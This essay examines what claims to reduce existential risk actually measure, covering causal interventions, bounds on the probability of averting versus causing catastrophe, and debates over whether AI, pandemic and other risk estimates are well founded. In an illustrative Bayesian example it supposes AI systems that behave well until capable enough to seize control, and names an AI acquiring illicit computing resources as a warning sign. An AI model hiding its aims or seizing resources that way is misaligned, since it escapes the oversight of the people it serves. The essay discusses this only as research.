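# Causal models and the probability of averting an existential catastrophe

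## What is being estimated when someone claims to avert a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Possible causes include asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. People who work to prevent such a catastrophe claim, openly or by implication, that their work makes it less probable, and some of them put a figure on the reduction. Researchers disagree about what should support such a figure. Some want a causal model, which is a written account of the steps by which the work prevents the catastrophe and the strength of each step. Others accept a number based on past cases or considered judgement. People use the same words for several different probabilities, so the dispute is hard to follow until it is clear which one the number measures.

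Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that an action averts it. In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time, and everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think it fantastically unlikely that he can. He answers that hell is not unlikely, since its probability is 50%. He is right about the 50%, but that gives you no reason to hand over the wallet, because the probability would be the same if he were a fraud.

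Critics sometimes call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging, after a puzzle in decision theory where a large enough promised payoff seems to oblige a person to accept an absurd offer. Defenders reply that the probability of an AI catastrophe is high. Thornley thinks this reply fails, but he also rejects the criticism, on the ground that individuals stand close to the people in power. The probability of a catastrophe sets an upper limit on a person's chance of averting it. If a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, nobody can have a 30% chance of averting it, but their chance could be anything up to 20%, including zero.

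### The quantities and the meaning of "do"

Let C be the catastrophe and a the action. The period must also be fixed, because the risk over a century differs from the risk over the whole future. Four definitions cover most of what people mean when they claim to avert C.

- Baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the action: P(C | do(not a)).
- Risk reduction is the baseline risk minus the risk with the action: P(C | do(not a)) − P(C | do(a)). It is negative if the action makes things worse.
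- The probability of averting is the probability that the catastrophe would happen without the action and would not happen with it.
- The probability of causing is the reverse: no catastrophe without the action, and a catastrophe with it.

The "do" means that a variable is set rather than observed. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, explain the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, and either of these can wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on can infer neither. To compute the effect of switching it on, Galles and Pearl replace the equation by which the season governs the sprinkler with "ON" and leave every other equation alone. Similarly, P(C | do(a)) is the probability of catastrophe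 when the equation for the action is replaced, so that the action happens regardless of the circumstances that usually prompt it.

Those circumstances can badly mislead an observer. In Galles and Pearl's example, an observer cannot tell whether higher taxes caused a recession or whether the indicators that experts consulted before raising taxes already pointed to one. Similarly, governments tend to spend more on protection when they see a threat coming, so the years of heaviest spending may also be the years of highest risk. A simple comparison of those years with others would then make protection appear to increase the risk.

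The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a small numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency one day in five. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days both chances are 10%. She therefore has about a 65% chance of a migraine on days when she eats a banana and about a 12% chance on days when she does not. But bananas do not cause her migraines, so her chance of a migraine is 26% whether she sets out to eat a banana or to abstain.

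Some decision theorists would question using the 26%. On evidential decision theory, at least in its simplest form, Cheryl should use the 65% and the 12% and leave the banana alone. Many philosophers think this is bad advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the disagreement disappears if Cheryl knows that she is intervening, because she then no longer believes that the deficiency is influencing her choice. The causal reading seems the only natural one for claims about averting catastrophe. A charity that says it lowers the risk of a pandemic means that it makes a pandemic less likely, not merely that its existence is evidence that the risk is lower.

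A claim of risk reduction is a causal claim by definition, however the claimant arrived at the number, but the claimant does not necessarily have to spell out the causal steps. A randomised trial of a blood-pressure drug can estimate the drug's effect even if nobody understands how the drug works, because it assigns the drug at random. Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, and it is an open question whether any other method can estimate the effect of an intervention without spelling out the causal steps.

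### Averting, causing and the difference between them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts people exposed to asbestos by what would happen to them with and without the exposure, and the same sorting works for possible futures. In some futures the catastrophe comes whatever anyone does about a; call these doomed. In others it never comes; call these safe. In the averted futures it comes only if nobody takes the action, and in the caused futures it comes only if somebody does. Then:

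baseline risk = doomed + averted

risk with the action = doomed + caused

risk reduction = averted − caused

The doomed futures cancel, so risk reduction equals the probability of averting minus the probability of causing. Two risk figures cannot recover the separate terms, because many combinations of averted and caused have the same difference. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far the data do confine them. Their name for the quantity is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) glosses it as the probability that an outcome would occur under treatment and would not occur without it. With "no catastrophe" as the outcome, this is the probability of averting, and their bounds become:

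max[0, P(C | do(not a)) − P(C | do(a))] ≤ P(averting) ≤ min[P(C | do(not a)), 1 − P(C | do(a))]

The lower bound holds because the probability of causing a catastrophe cannot be negative. The upper bound holds because the action averts a catastrophe only if one would occur without the action and none would occur with it, so the probability of averting cannot exceed the probability of either condition. Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without adding assumptions.

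Suppose the risk is 20% without the action and 19% with it. The probability of averting is then at least 1% and at most 20%, the smaller of 20% and 81%. The probability of causing is always one percentage point lower, so it lies between 0% and 19%. Each row below fits the two risk figures exactly.

| | Doomed | Averted | Caused | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action can never cause the catastrophe | 19% | 1% | 0% | 80% |
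| An intermediate case | 9% | 11% | 10% | 70% |
| The action changes the outcome as often as possible | 0% | 20% | 19% | 61% |

An ordinary policy could produce the bottom row. For example, a policy might take a dangerous technology away from one developer and give it to another, when the first would cause a catastrophe in 20% of futures and the second in a quite different 19%. The policy would avert catastrophe in many futures, cause it in nearly as many, and lower the overall risk by one percentage point.

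The top row requires what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that the action could never turn a safe outcome into a catastrophe. The probability of averting equals the risk reduction only in this case. Thornley's stranger satisfies monotonicity because he either fixes the coin or does nothing. Much real work on catastrophic risk probably does not, since a laboratory that studies a pathogen to make a vaccine might also leak it, and a safety technique might lead a company to release something it would otherwise have kept back.

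The probability of averting also may not be well defined. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, object that it presupposes a settled fact about what would have happened under the option nobody took, which they think makes sense only in a fully deterministic universe. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that the assumption-free bounds still hold in models where the outcome remains partly random after every cause is fixed. On their account, if there are no hidden causes and the outcome is pure chance, the outcomes with and without the action are independent, so their probabilities multiply. In the example, where the action lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, it then averts the catastrophe with probability 0.20 × 0.81, or 16.2%, and causes it with probability 0.80 × 0.19, or 15.2%. An action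 that had no effect and left the risk at 20% would have a 16% probability of each. This is a good reason to distrust a large probability of averting that is reported without the probability of causing.

### Who needs the difference and who needs both parts

Someone who maximises expected value needs only the difference between P(averting) and P(causing), which is the risk reduction. If a catastrophe would destroy value V and the action sacrifices value k, the expected gain is V × P(averting) − V × P(causing) − k, or V × (risk reduction) − k. All three rows of the table are therefore worth the same to this person.

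Medical statisticians still disagree about the merits of that attitude. In the standard example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Dawid and Senn say to treat, because the recovery rate is higher, and they add that any other rule will produce fewer recoveries. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, want doctors to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately. On the trial figures alone, the probability of benefit is between 28% and 49%, and the probability of harm, meaning that the treatment kills a patient who would have lived without it, is between 0% and 21%.

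A decision-maker who minds causing harm more than failing to prevent it can use a rule from Watson and Beckers and act only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. Here λ measures aversion to harm. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary rule, which is why Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, describe the proposal as a generalisation of standard practice. With λ = 2, a value from the medical debate, and the fall in risk from 20% to 19%, the probability of averting the catastrophe must be more than three times the probability of causing it. The two differ by one percentage point, so the probability of causing it must be below 0.5%. The risk figures allow that probability to be as high as 19%, so the harm-averse person cannot decide from them, while the expected-value maximiser needs only V and k as well.

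Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the dispute makes little practical difference, because analyses of harm based on experiments alone always agree with those based on counterfactuals. Their result concerns when an analysis detects harm, and it does not supply the missing split for someone whose λ is above zero.

The case for separate accounting also seems weaker for extinction than for medicine. A treatment harms different patients from the ones it helps, and a doctor may owe something to each of them. With extinction, the same people face both the chance that an intervention saves them and the chance that it kills them, and they would presumably prefer the lower total risk. Someone who thinks causing a disaster is worse than failing to stop one still has a reason to want separate estimates of the two chances.

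### Whose effect, and compared with what

The letter a can stand for one person's decision to take a job, the existence of a whole research field, or a government's programme, and the risk reductions may differ by many orders of magnitude. High baseline risk is a much better argument that a large-scale action would reduce the risk than that a small-scale one would. If a technology has a 20% chance of ending civilisation, it is fairly safe to assume that a government with the power to license or ban it could lower that chance. It does not follow that a single reader of the news could, and Thornley's story is a counterexample to that inference.

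Dividing a field's effect by its size gives an average effect, and someone choosing a career wants the marginal effect, which is the change from adding one more person. Say that 10,000 researchers together lower the risk from 20% to 19%. The average is one in a million each. The marginal effect depends on how the work adds up:

- If the reduction grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the ten-thousandth adds about half the average, or one in two million.
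- If the whole benefit comes from a discovery that 5,000 people would have been enough to make, the ten-thousandth adds nothing.
- If the discovery needs all 10,000, every one of them has a marginal effect of a full percentage point. Ten thousand people can then each truthfully claim the same point, and their claims add up to far more than the field achieved.

The alternative to the action needs to be defined just as carefully. When someone declines a job, the employer usually hires somebody else. An intervention in the "do" sense sets one thing and lets everything else respond as it normally would, including the employer's hiring. The risk reduction from taking the job is therefore the difference in risk between a world where this person has the job and the replacement works elsewhere, and a world where the two are swapped.

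### What makes a causal model explicit

A causal model is explicit if it states the steps from the action to the outcome and how each step depends on the others, so that a reader can compute the effect of intervening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero otherwise, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. If the gas is connected, the knob is on high and someone presses the igniter, the meat comes out well done. If someone then overrides the controls and sets the flame to low, the reader can replace the flame equation with "low" and solve again to find that the meat comes out rare.

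A causal diagram shows which things depend on which, but not how strongly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps causal pathways from sources of AI risk to harm in order to find places where protective measures could act. That is a sensible use of a causal diagram, but without the strengths of the dependencies, it can't be used to estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk.

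This three-step model uses invented numbers. A research group is considering writing a test for a dangerous fault in a new technology. If the test exists, a regulator may adopt it. Adoption makes the developer more likely to repair the fault before release, and repair makes a catastrophe less likely.

| Step | If the previous step happens | If it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator adopts a test | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
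| The developer repairs the fault | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| A catastrophe follows | 5% | 25% | 20 points |

Without the group's work, the regulator finds a test elsewhere 10% of the time. The chance of repair is then 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 25%, and the risk is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 20%. With the group's work, the chance of repair rises to 30% and the risk falls to 19%. The reduction is the product of the three differences, 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. Multiplying the differences works here because the test affects the outcome only through repair. If the test also reassured the public and sped up the release, the model would need another arrow and the answer would change.

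Writing the steps down also helps separate the chance of averting a catastrophe from the chance of causing one. Mueller (2021), in a thesis on these probabilities, writes that the bounds are "often too loose to be informative" and narrows them by adding a causal model. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* gets tighter bounds from diagrams that are only partly known. In the invented example, the group's work can change the final outcome only if all three steps respond to it. The regulator's decision can depend on the work in at most 30% of cases, made up of 20% in which it adopts a test only with the work and 10% in which it adopts one only without it. The same reasoning gives at most 90% for the repair and 30% for the catastrophe.

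If unrelated factors govern the three steps, the work makes a difference in at most 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 8.1% of futures. The probability of averting must still exceed the probability of causing by one percentage point, so they are at most 4.55% and 3.55%, respectively. The two risk figures alone gave limits of 20% and 19%. A person with λ = 2, who needs the probability of causing to be below 0.5%, still cannot act on the new range, but she now knows which steps she needs to learn more about. However, if one hidden condition, such as a generally lax government, influences both the adoption of tests and the repair of faults, the multiplication and the 4.55% limit are no longer valid.

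## The view that a number needs past cases or a tested theory

The regulator example yields a one-point reduction in risk, but nobody has any reason to believe its inputs. On the strictest view of existential risk estimates, most published figures have the same defect, because a probability is acceptable only if it comes from the frequency of similar past cases or from a theory that has survived testing. Critics say forecasters have neither for the catastrophes that people argue about most.

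Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make this case about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they gave an 80% probability to aliens landing on Earth in the next ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence before taking the figure seriously. They think people have forgotten to ask the same of forecasters who put a number on human extinction from AI.

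### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgement.

Insurers use induction to estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. One insurer might use drivers in the same city and another might use drivers of the same age. Their estimates might differ by 20%, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

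Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with Sherlock Holmes, who says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be this precise because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and he doesn't know only which bust holds it. Among existential risks, Narayanan and Kapoor accept deduction only for asteroid impact, because it involves a purely physical system. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far shakier than anything in asteroid modelling, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

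A forecaster with no reference class and no theory can still report a personal probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think this only hides the lack of both. They argue that judgement has to draw on induction, deduction or a mixture of them, and that a forecaster who reports only the number avoids showing which. They also reject appeals to track record, since someone who is good at predicting elections has not shown any skill at predicting extinction.

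They add the political premise that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply the explanation. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would impose a sacrifice on the people and companies that benefit from open models.

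All of this concerns the baseline risk, and a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that AI has a well-defined baseline. With climate change, the baseline is business as usual. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a product, so it is hard to say what AI development without safety work would look like. The reader concludes that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI. That seems too pessimistic for estimating the effect of a single action, since the baseline can include whatever safety work companies would do anyway. The size of the risk reduction still depends on the baseline. An action that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by one percentage point if the baseline is 10%, and by one in ten million if the baseline is one in a million.

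### Why the estimates spread so widely

Disagreements of that size are common. AI researchers in one large survey gave answers from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In another survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to the blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

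Even good data may not help much. Researchers compiled data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period and found that the death tolls followed a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as its size rises. When titotal extended the trend to the whole human population, he got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, a figure he advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and he had to extrapolate over seven more. The exponent, which sets how fast the chance falls, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

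The wording of a question can matter almost as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to stay close to the first number that comes to mind.

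His other reasons are less dramatic:

- Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, encourage each other to give numbers even when they have little information.
- A guess at the population of Tanzania has natural limits, but a guess at a small probability can be wrong by almost any factor.
- People who want to sound humble avoid very low probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might give Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.
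- Errors compound when a forecaster multiplies many steps.
- Vivid films, wishful thinking and pride in one's own field can all distort a guess.
- Once a respected thinker says 5%, others tend to cluster around 5%.

titotal illustrates the problem with multiplying steps by a forecast from 2015. Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, on the assumption that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. The likely mistake was to ignore the correlation between stages, because a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next.

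titotal concludes that existential risk estimates are so uncertain that they confuse more than they inform. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. A wide spread proves that many of the estimates are badly wrong, but some forecasters may have better grounds than others, and the most striking result comes from members of the public who had probably never thought about the question.

### The demand for a formal model

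The economist Tyler Cowen has asked for a theory of AI risk that can be tested. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) introduces an interview in which he argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case. The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his comparison with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them and see them tested against data. For AI, he said, after some 20 years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done".

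*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* offers a model and complains that the people worried about AI had basically ignored Cowen. A commenter on the forum post built a small simulation, sent it to Cowen, and reported that he agreed it was cool but not evidence. Cowen evidently wants data as well as equations. Even without data, equations are useful because critics can find mistakes in them. Cowen's blog post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) praises titotal for finding mistakes in AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress. titotal found that the forecast gave a probability of about 40% to a growth curve that is certain to reach infinity within a couple of years.

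Another commenter on the forum post asks what model Cowen would have accepted, ten million years ago, of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants posed to ground sloths' descendants. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who foresaw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about weapons. This is a good argument against treating the lack of a model as evidence of safety, but it does not give a probability, because the commenter chose the case knowing how it turned out, and people could have told similar stories about many animals that never threatened anyone.

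### When more evidence does not bring people together

A probability that starts as a guess can become respectable if evidence gradually corrects it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this need not happen when people dispute which mechanism is at work. The essay calls a probability canonical if it is stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. Its argument uses Bayes' rule:

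odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben weigh two hypotheses about AI systems that now behave well. Under the dangerous hypothesis, the systems will try to take control once they are capable enough, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. Under the safe one, they will keep behaving well, and the risk is 1%. Ana gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 80%, so her overall estimate of the risk is 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 1% = 40.2%. Ben gives it 10%, so his estimate is 5.9%. A year then passes without a catastrophe. This was equally probable under both hypotheses, because today's systems are not yet capable enough to take control, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither person's odds change. Ten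 more such years would make no difference. If each observation had instead been twice as probable under the safe hypothesis, ten of them would have brought Ana's and Ben's estimates close together.

| | Ana's risk | Ben's risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40.2% | 5.9% |
| After ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 1 | 40.2% | 5.9% |
| After ten observations, each twice as probable on the safe hypothesis | 1.2% | 1.0% |

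The dispute also affects estimates of an intervention's value. Suppose a monitoring method would cut the risk from 50% to 40% if the dangerous hypothesis is true and have no effect if the safe one is. Ana thinks the method lowers the risk by eight percentage points and Ben thinks it lowers it by one, although they agree completely about how it works.

The same evidence can even move people's estimates in opposite directions. In the essay's example, a new AI model discovers many previously unknown software flaws. One observer concludes that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it and raises her estimate, while another expects the shock to lead to regulation and lowers his. As a remedy, the essay suggests that rivals agree in advance on an observable precursor of the catastrophe and on which way it should move their estimates. One of its examples of a precursor is an AI system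 acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

The essay also identifies a problem with how the event is defined. Nobody can confirm that humanity has permanently lost its potential by watching a finite stretch of the future, because recovery might come later. Any workable test must therefore misclassify some futures. This problem seems much smaller for extinction, which happens at a definite time and leaves nobody to recover.

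In the comments below the LessWrong essay, a critic objects that the everyday world already contains enough evidence about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. The author correctly answers that the quantity of evidence is irrelevant if it is equally likely under each hypothesis (a likelihood ratio of 1). But that is an assumption about particular hypotheses, and the essay applies it too widely when it claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave prior beliefs intact. A hypothesis that puts the risk at 50% per century gives ten safe centuries a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, so they would count heavily against it. The ratio stays at 1 only if the danger begins at a level of ability that no system has reached and the rival hypotheses agree about how weaker systems will behave in tests.

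### Judgement, inaction and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that AI extinction differs from other events in degree, not in kind. They quote the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock on a possible Greek exit from the eurozone. An exit looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could also class it as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. If the difference is one of degree, their argument needs a threshold for how poor the comparison can be before a number becomes worthless, and they don't give one.

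In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) applies this point to nuclear war. Forecasters have one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls as evidence. She cites James Acton's view that forecasting from this record is about as hard as predicting a modern American election from those held before 1804, though he thinks it is still worth trying. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that a solid case for a very unlikely disaster may be less useful than a rich set of speculative cases for a larger risk, and a government that relied only on well-founded numbers might prepare mainly for asteroid impacts.

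A government that refuses to give a number must still decide whether to restrict the technology. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. If it maximises expected value, it should allow the technology only if the restriction would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 100,000. It needs to judge whether the reduction is above or below that threshold, but it does not need an exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this way of deciding when the stakes are so large. They nevertheless say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a causal claim about an unprecedented event. As Aryeh Englander says in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published their essay, uncertainty can be used to argue for either side.

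Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advocates of restrictions should bear a heavier burden of proof because they want to limit people's freedom. This is reasonable, but allowing a technology can also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Those people could ask the government to justify its belief that the risk is low, and they could reject an unsupported low estimate as reasonably as the developer could reject an unsupported high one. The legitimacy premise seems to require reasons from both sides, and it favours inaction only if exposing people to a risk needs less justification than restricting them.

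Hickman defends stating probabilities mainly because it reveals disagreements that words hide. In her example, one person puts AI existential risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The first person's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000. This mistake supports her case, since nobody could have caught it if that person had only called the risk "very low".

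### What the view rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in public policy, above all in policy that restricts people. They do not object to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to events that do not repeat.

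The political premise and the argument about evidence therefore have different scopes. A donor who funds pandemic research because she thinks it lowers the risk by one in a million coerces nobody and owes the public no explanation. But if no reference class or theory supports her figure, using it privately doesn't make it more accurate. The argument about evidence gives her a reason to treat the number as tentative and to ask the charity how it was calculated, though she may still decide that a poorly supported estimate is the best she can get.

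## The view that a reasoned credence is enough

Like a government deciding whether to restrict a technology, a donor has to act even if she cannot defend a probability. Suppose she is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on malaria nets or on AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, assume that nets save one life for about every $4,000, so $1 billion would save 250,000 people. If she buys the nets because she expects them to save more of the 8 billion people alive today, she is acting as if the AI work would lower the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 32,000, and she has no reference class or tested theory for that belief either.

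People who defend acting on a credence, which is a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability, argue that every choice implies some probability or at least a limit on one. They still require the credence to be reasonable. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) uses "probability" to mean roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the available evidence. By this definition, even an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a similar definition but allows for people's limited ability to work out what their evidence supports. Both definitions require reasons for a credence but not a mechanism.

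It is also hard to believe that a large, well-aimed effort would achieve almost nothing. Tarsney thinks one percentage point is a very safe lower bound on how much humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years if everyone worked on nothing else throughout. Someone who puts the increase at one in a million has to be nearly certain that humanity will survive anyway, that nothing could save it, or that the work would do about as much harm as good. The first two are confident claims about unprecedented events, and a person who distrusts predictions about such events is badly placed to make them.

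This argument seems convincing for humanity as a whole, but it is much less convincing for one donor or researcher. Most of the published numbers come from attempts to estimate the effect of a small effort from the effect of a large one.

### Dividing a total among the contributors

A top-down estimate assumes a total risk reduction for a whole field or budget and divides it among the contributors. In its fullest form it multiplies three numbers:

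risk reduction = baseline risk × fraction removed by the whole effort × contributor's share

Some estimators merge the first two and assume a reduction in percentage points directly. The multiplication is trivial, so everything depends on the inputs.

Greaves and MacAskill write that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work. Experts tend to put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1–10%, and Greaves and MacAskill conservatively assume at least 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid the catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two figures gives a reduction in risk of at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They say the money could fund technical research and policy work, but they do not set out steps by which either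 would prevent a catastrophe.

They think an individual donor's effect is roughly proportional to the amount given, so a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. They accept that small donations might do less than their proportional share, but think it more likely that such donations do more, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first.

Tarsney's estimate has the same structure but far more pessimistic inputs. He assumes that all of humanity's labour over a thousand years would change the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10¹³ hours a year, or 10¹⁶ hours in total. A grant of $1 million pays ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. Two trillionths of one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. His example is a grant for research on pandemic risks,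 but the calculation would give the same number for any other project at the same price. He calls the result almost certainly far too pessimistic, since early work should matter more than late work, and says he could justify raising it by several orders of magnitude.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, come closer to describing a mechanism. They consider spending about $250 billion over a century to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. Better systems would identify a new pathogen sooner, so officials could slow its spread with measures such as social distancing. Hospitals could also keep more patients alive by treating symptoms, even without a vaccine. The World Bank had estimated that such systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cut this to 1% for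 existential risks, because an attacker who could threaten everyone would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. This is a sensible reason to choose a number below 20%, but it doesn't show why that number should be 1%.

They took the baseline from three sources: a survey of conference participants, a study of laboratory accidents, and an extrapolation from the death tolls of terrorism and war. The accident study estimated only the chance of a pandemic, so they had to assume how often a pandemic would become an existential catastrophe. They chose 1 in 10,000 and called the figure "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting estimates of extinction risk per century range from 1.6 in a million to 2%.

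Converting these estimates to a common price makes them easier to compare.

| | Spending | Reduction in risk | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | $1 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest baseline | $250 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest baseline | $250 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tarsney | $1 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

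The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 500,000. Some of this difference arises without any disagreement, because the rows cover different risks and periods, and because Tarsney was looking for a lower bound, as were Greaves and MacAskill. But the table doesn't contain a best estimate for a donor who wants one.

The numbers also tend to look better supported when other people reuse them. Greaves and MacAskill write that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used World Bank figures to generate the 1%, although the World Bank's figure was 20% and the 1% was an assumption. The forum post *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* combines the same 1% with a 3% baseline and gets a cost of $104,167 per life saved. It then notes that the original estimate was meant to be conservative and settles on $1,000 as a rough best guess, partly because the same work would also prevent smaller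 pandemics. The post also cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Its author could not tell whether this meant one percentage point or one hundredth of the risk, which differ by a factor of ten at the post's 10% baseline.

### Two figures that are not estimates of anyone's effect

Bostrom's "one millionth of one percentage point" often appears alongside these estimates, but he uses it to show what a reduction in existential risk would be worth. He assumes that Earth will stay habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk by that amount, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives. This value comes from the size of the future, so it doesn't show what such a reduction would cost or whether anyone could achieve it.

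David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* argues that this apparently small reduction is in fact very large, and that Bostrom's description of it is misleading. A small reduction in the risk over the whole future can require a very large reduction in the risk per century. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for this century are fairly typical. An action that lowered the risk in this century alone by 10⁻⁸ would therefore be worth 10⁸ lives only if later centuries were extraordinarily safe.

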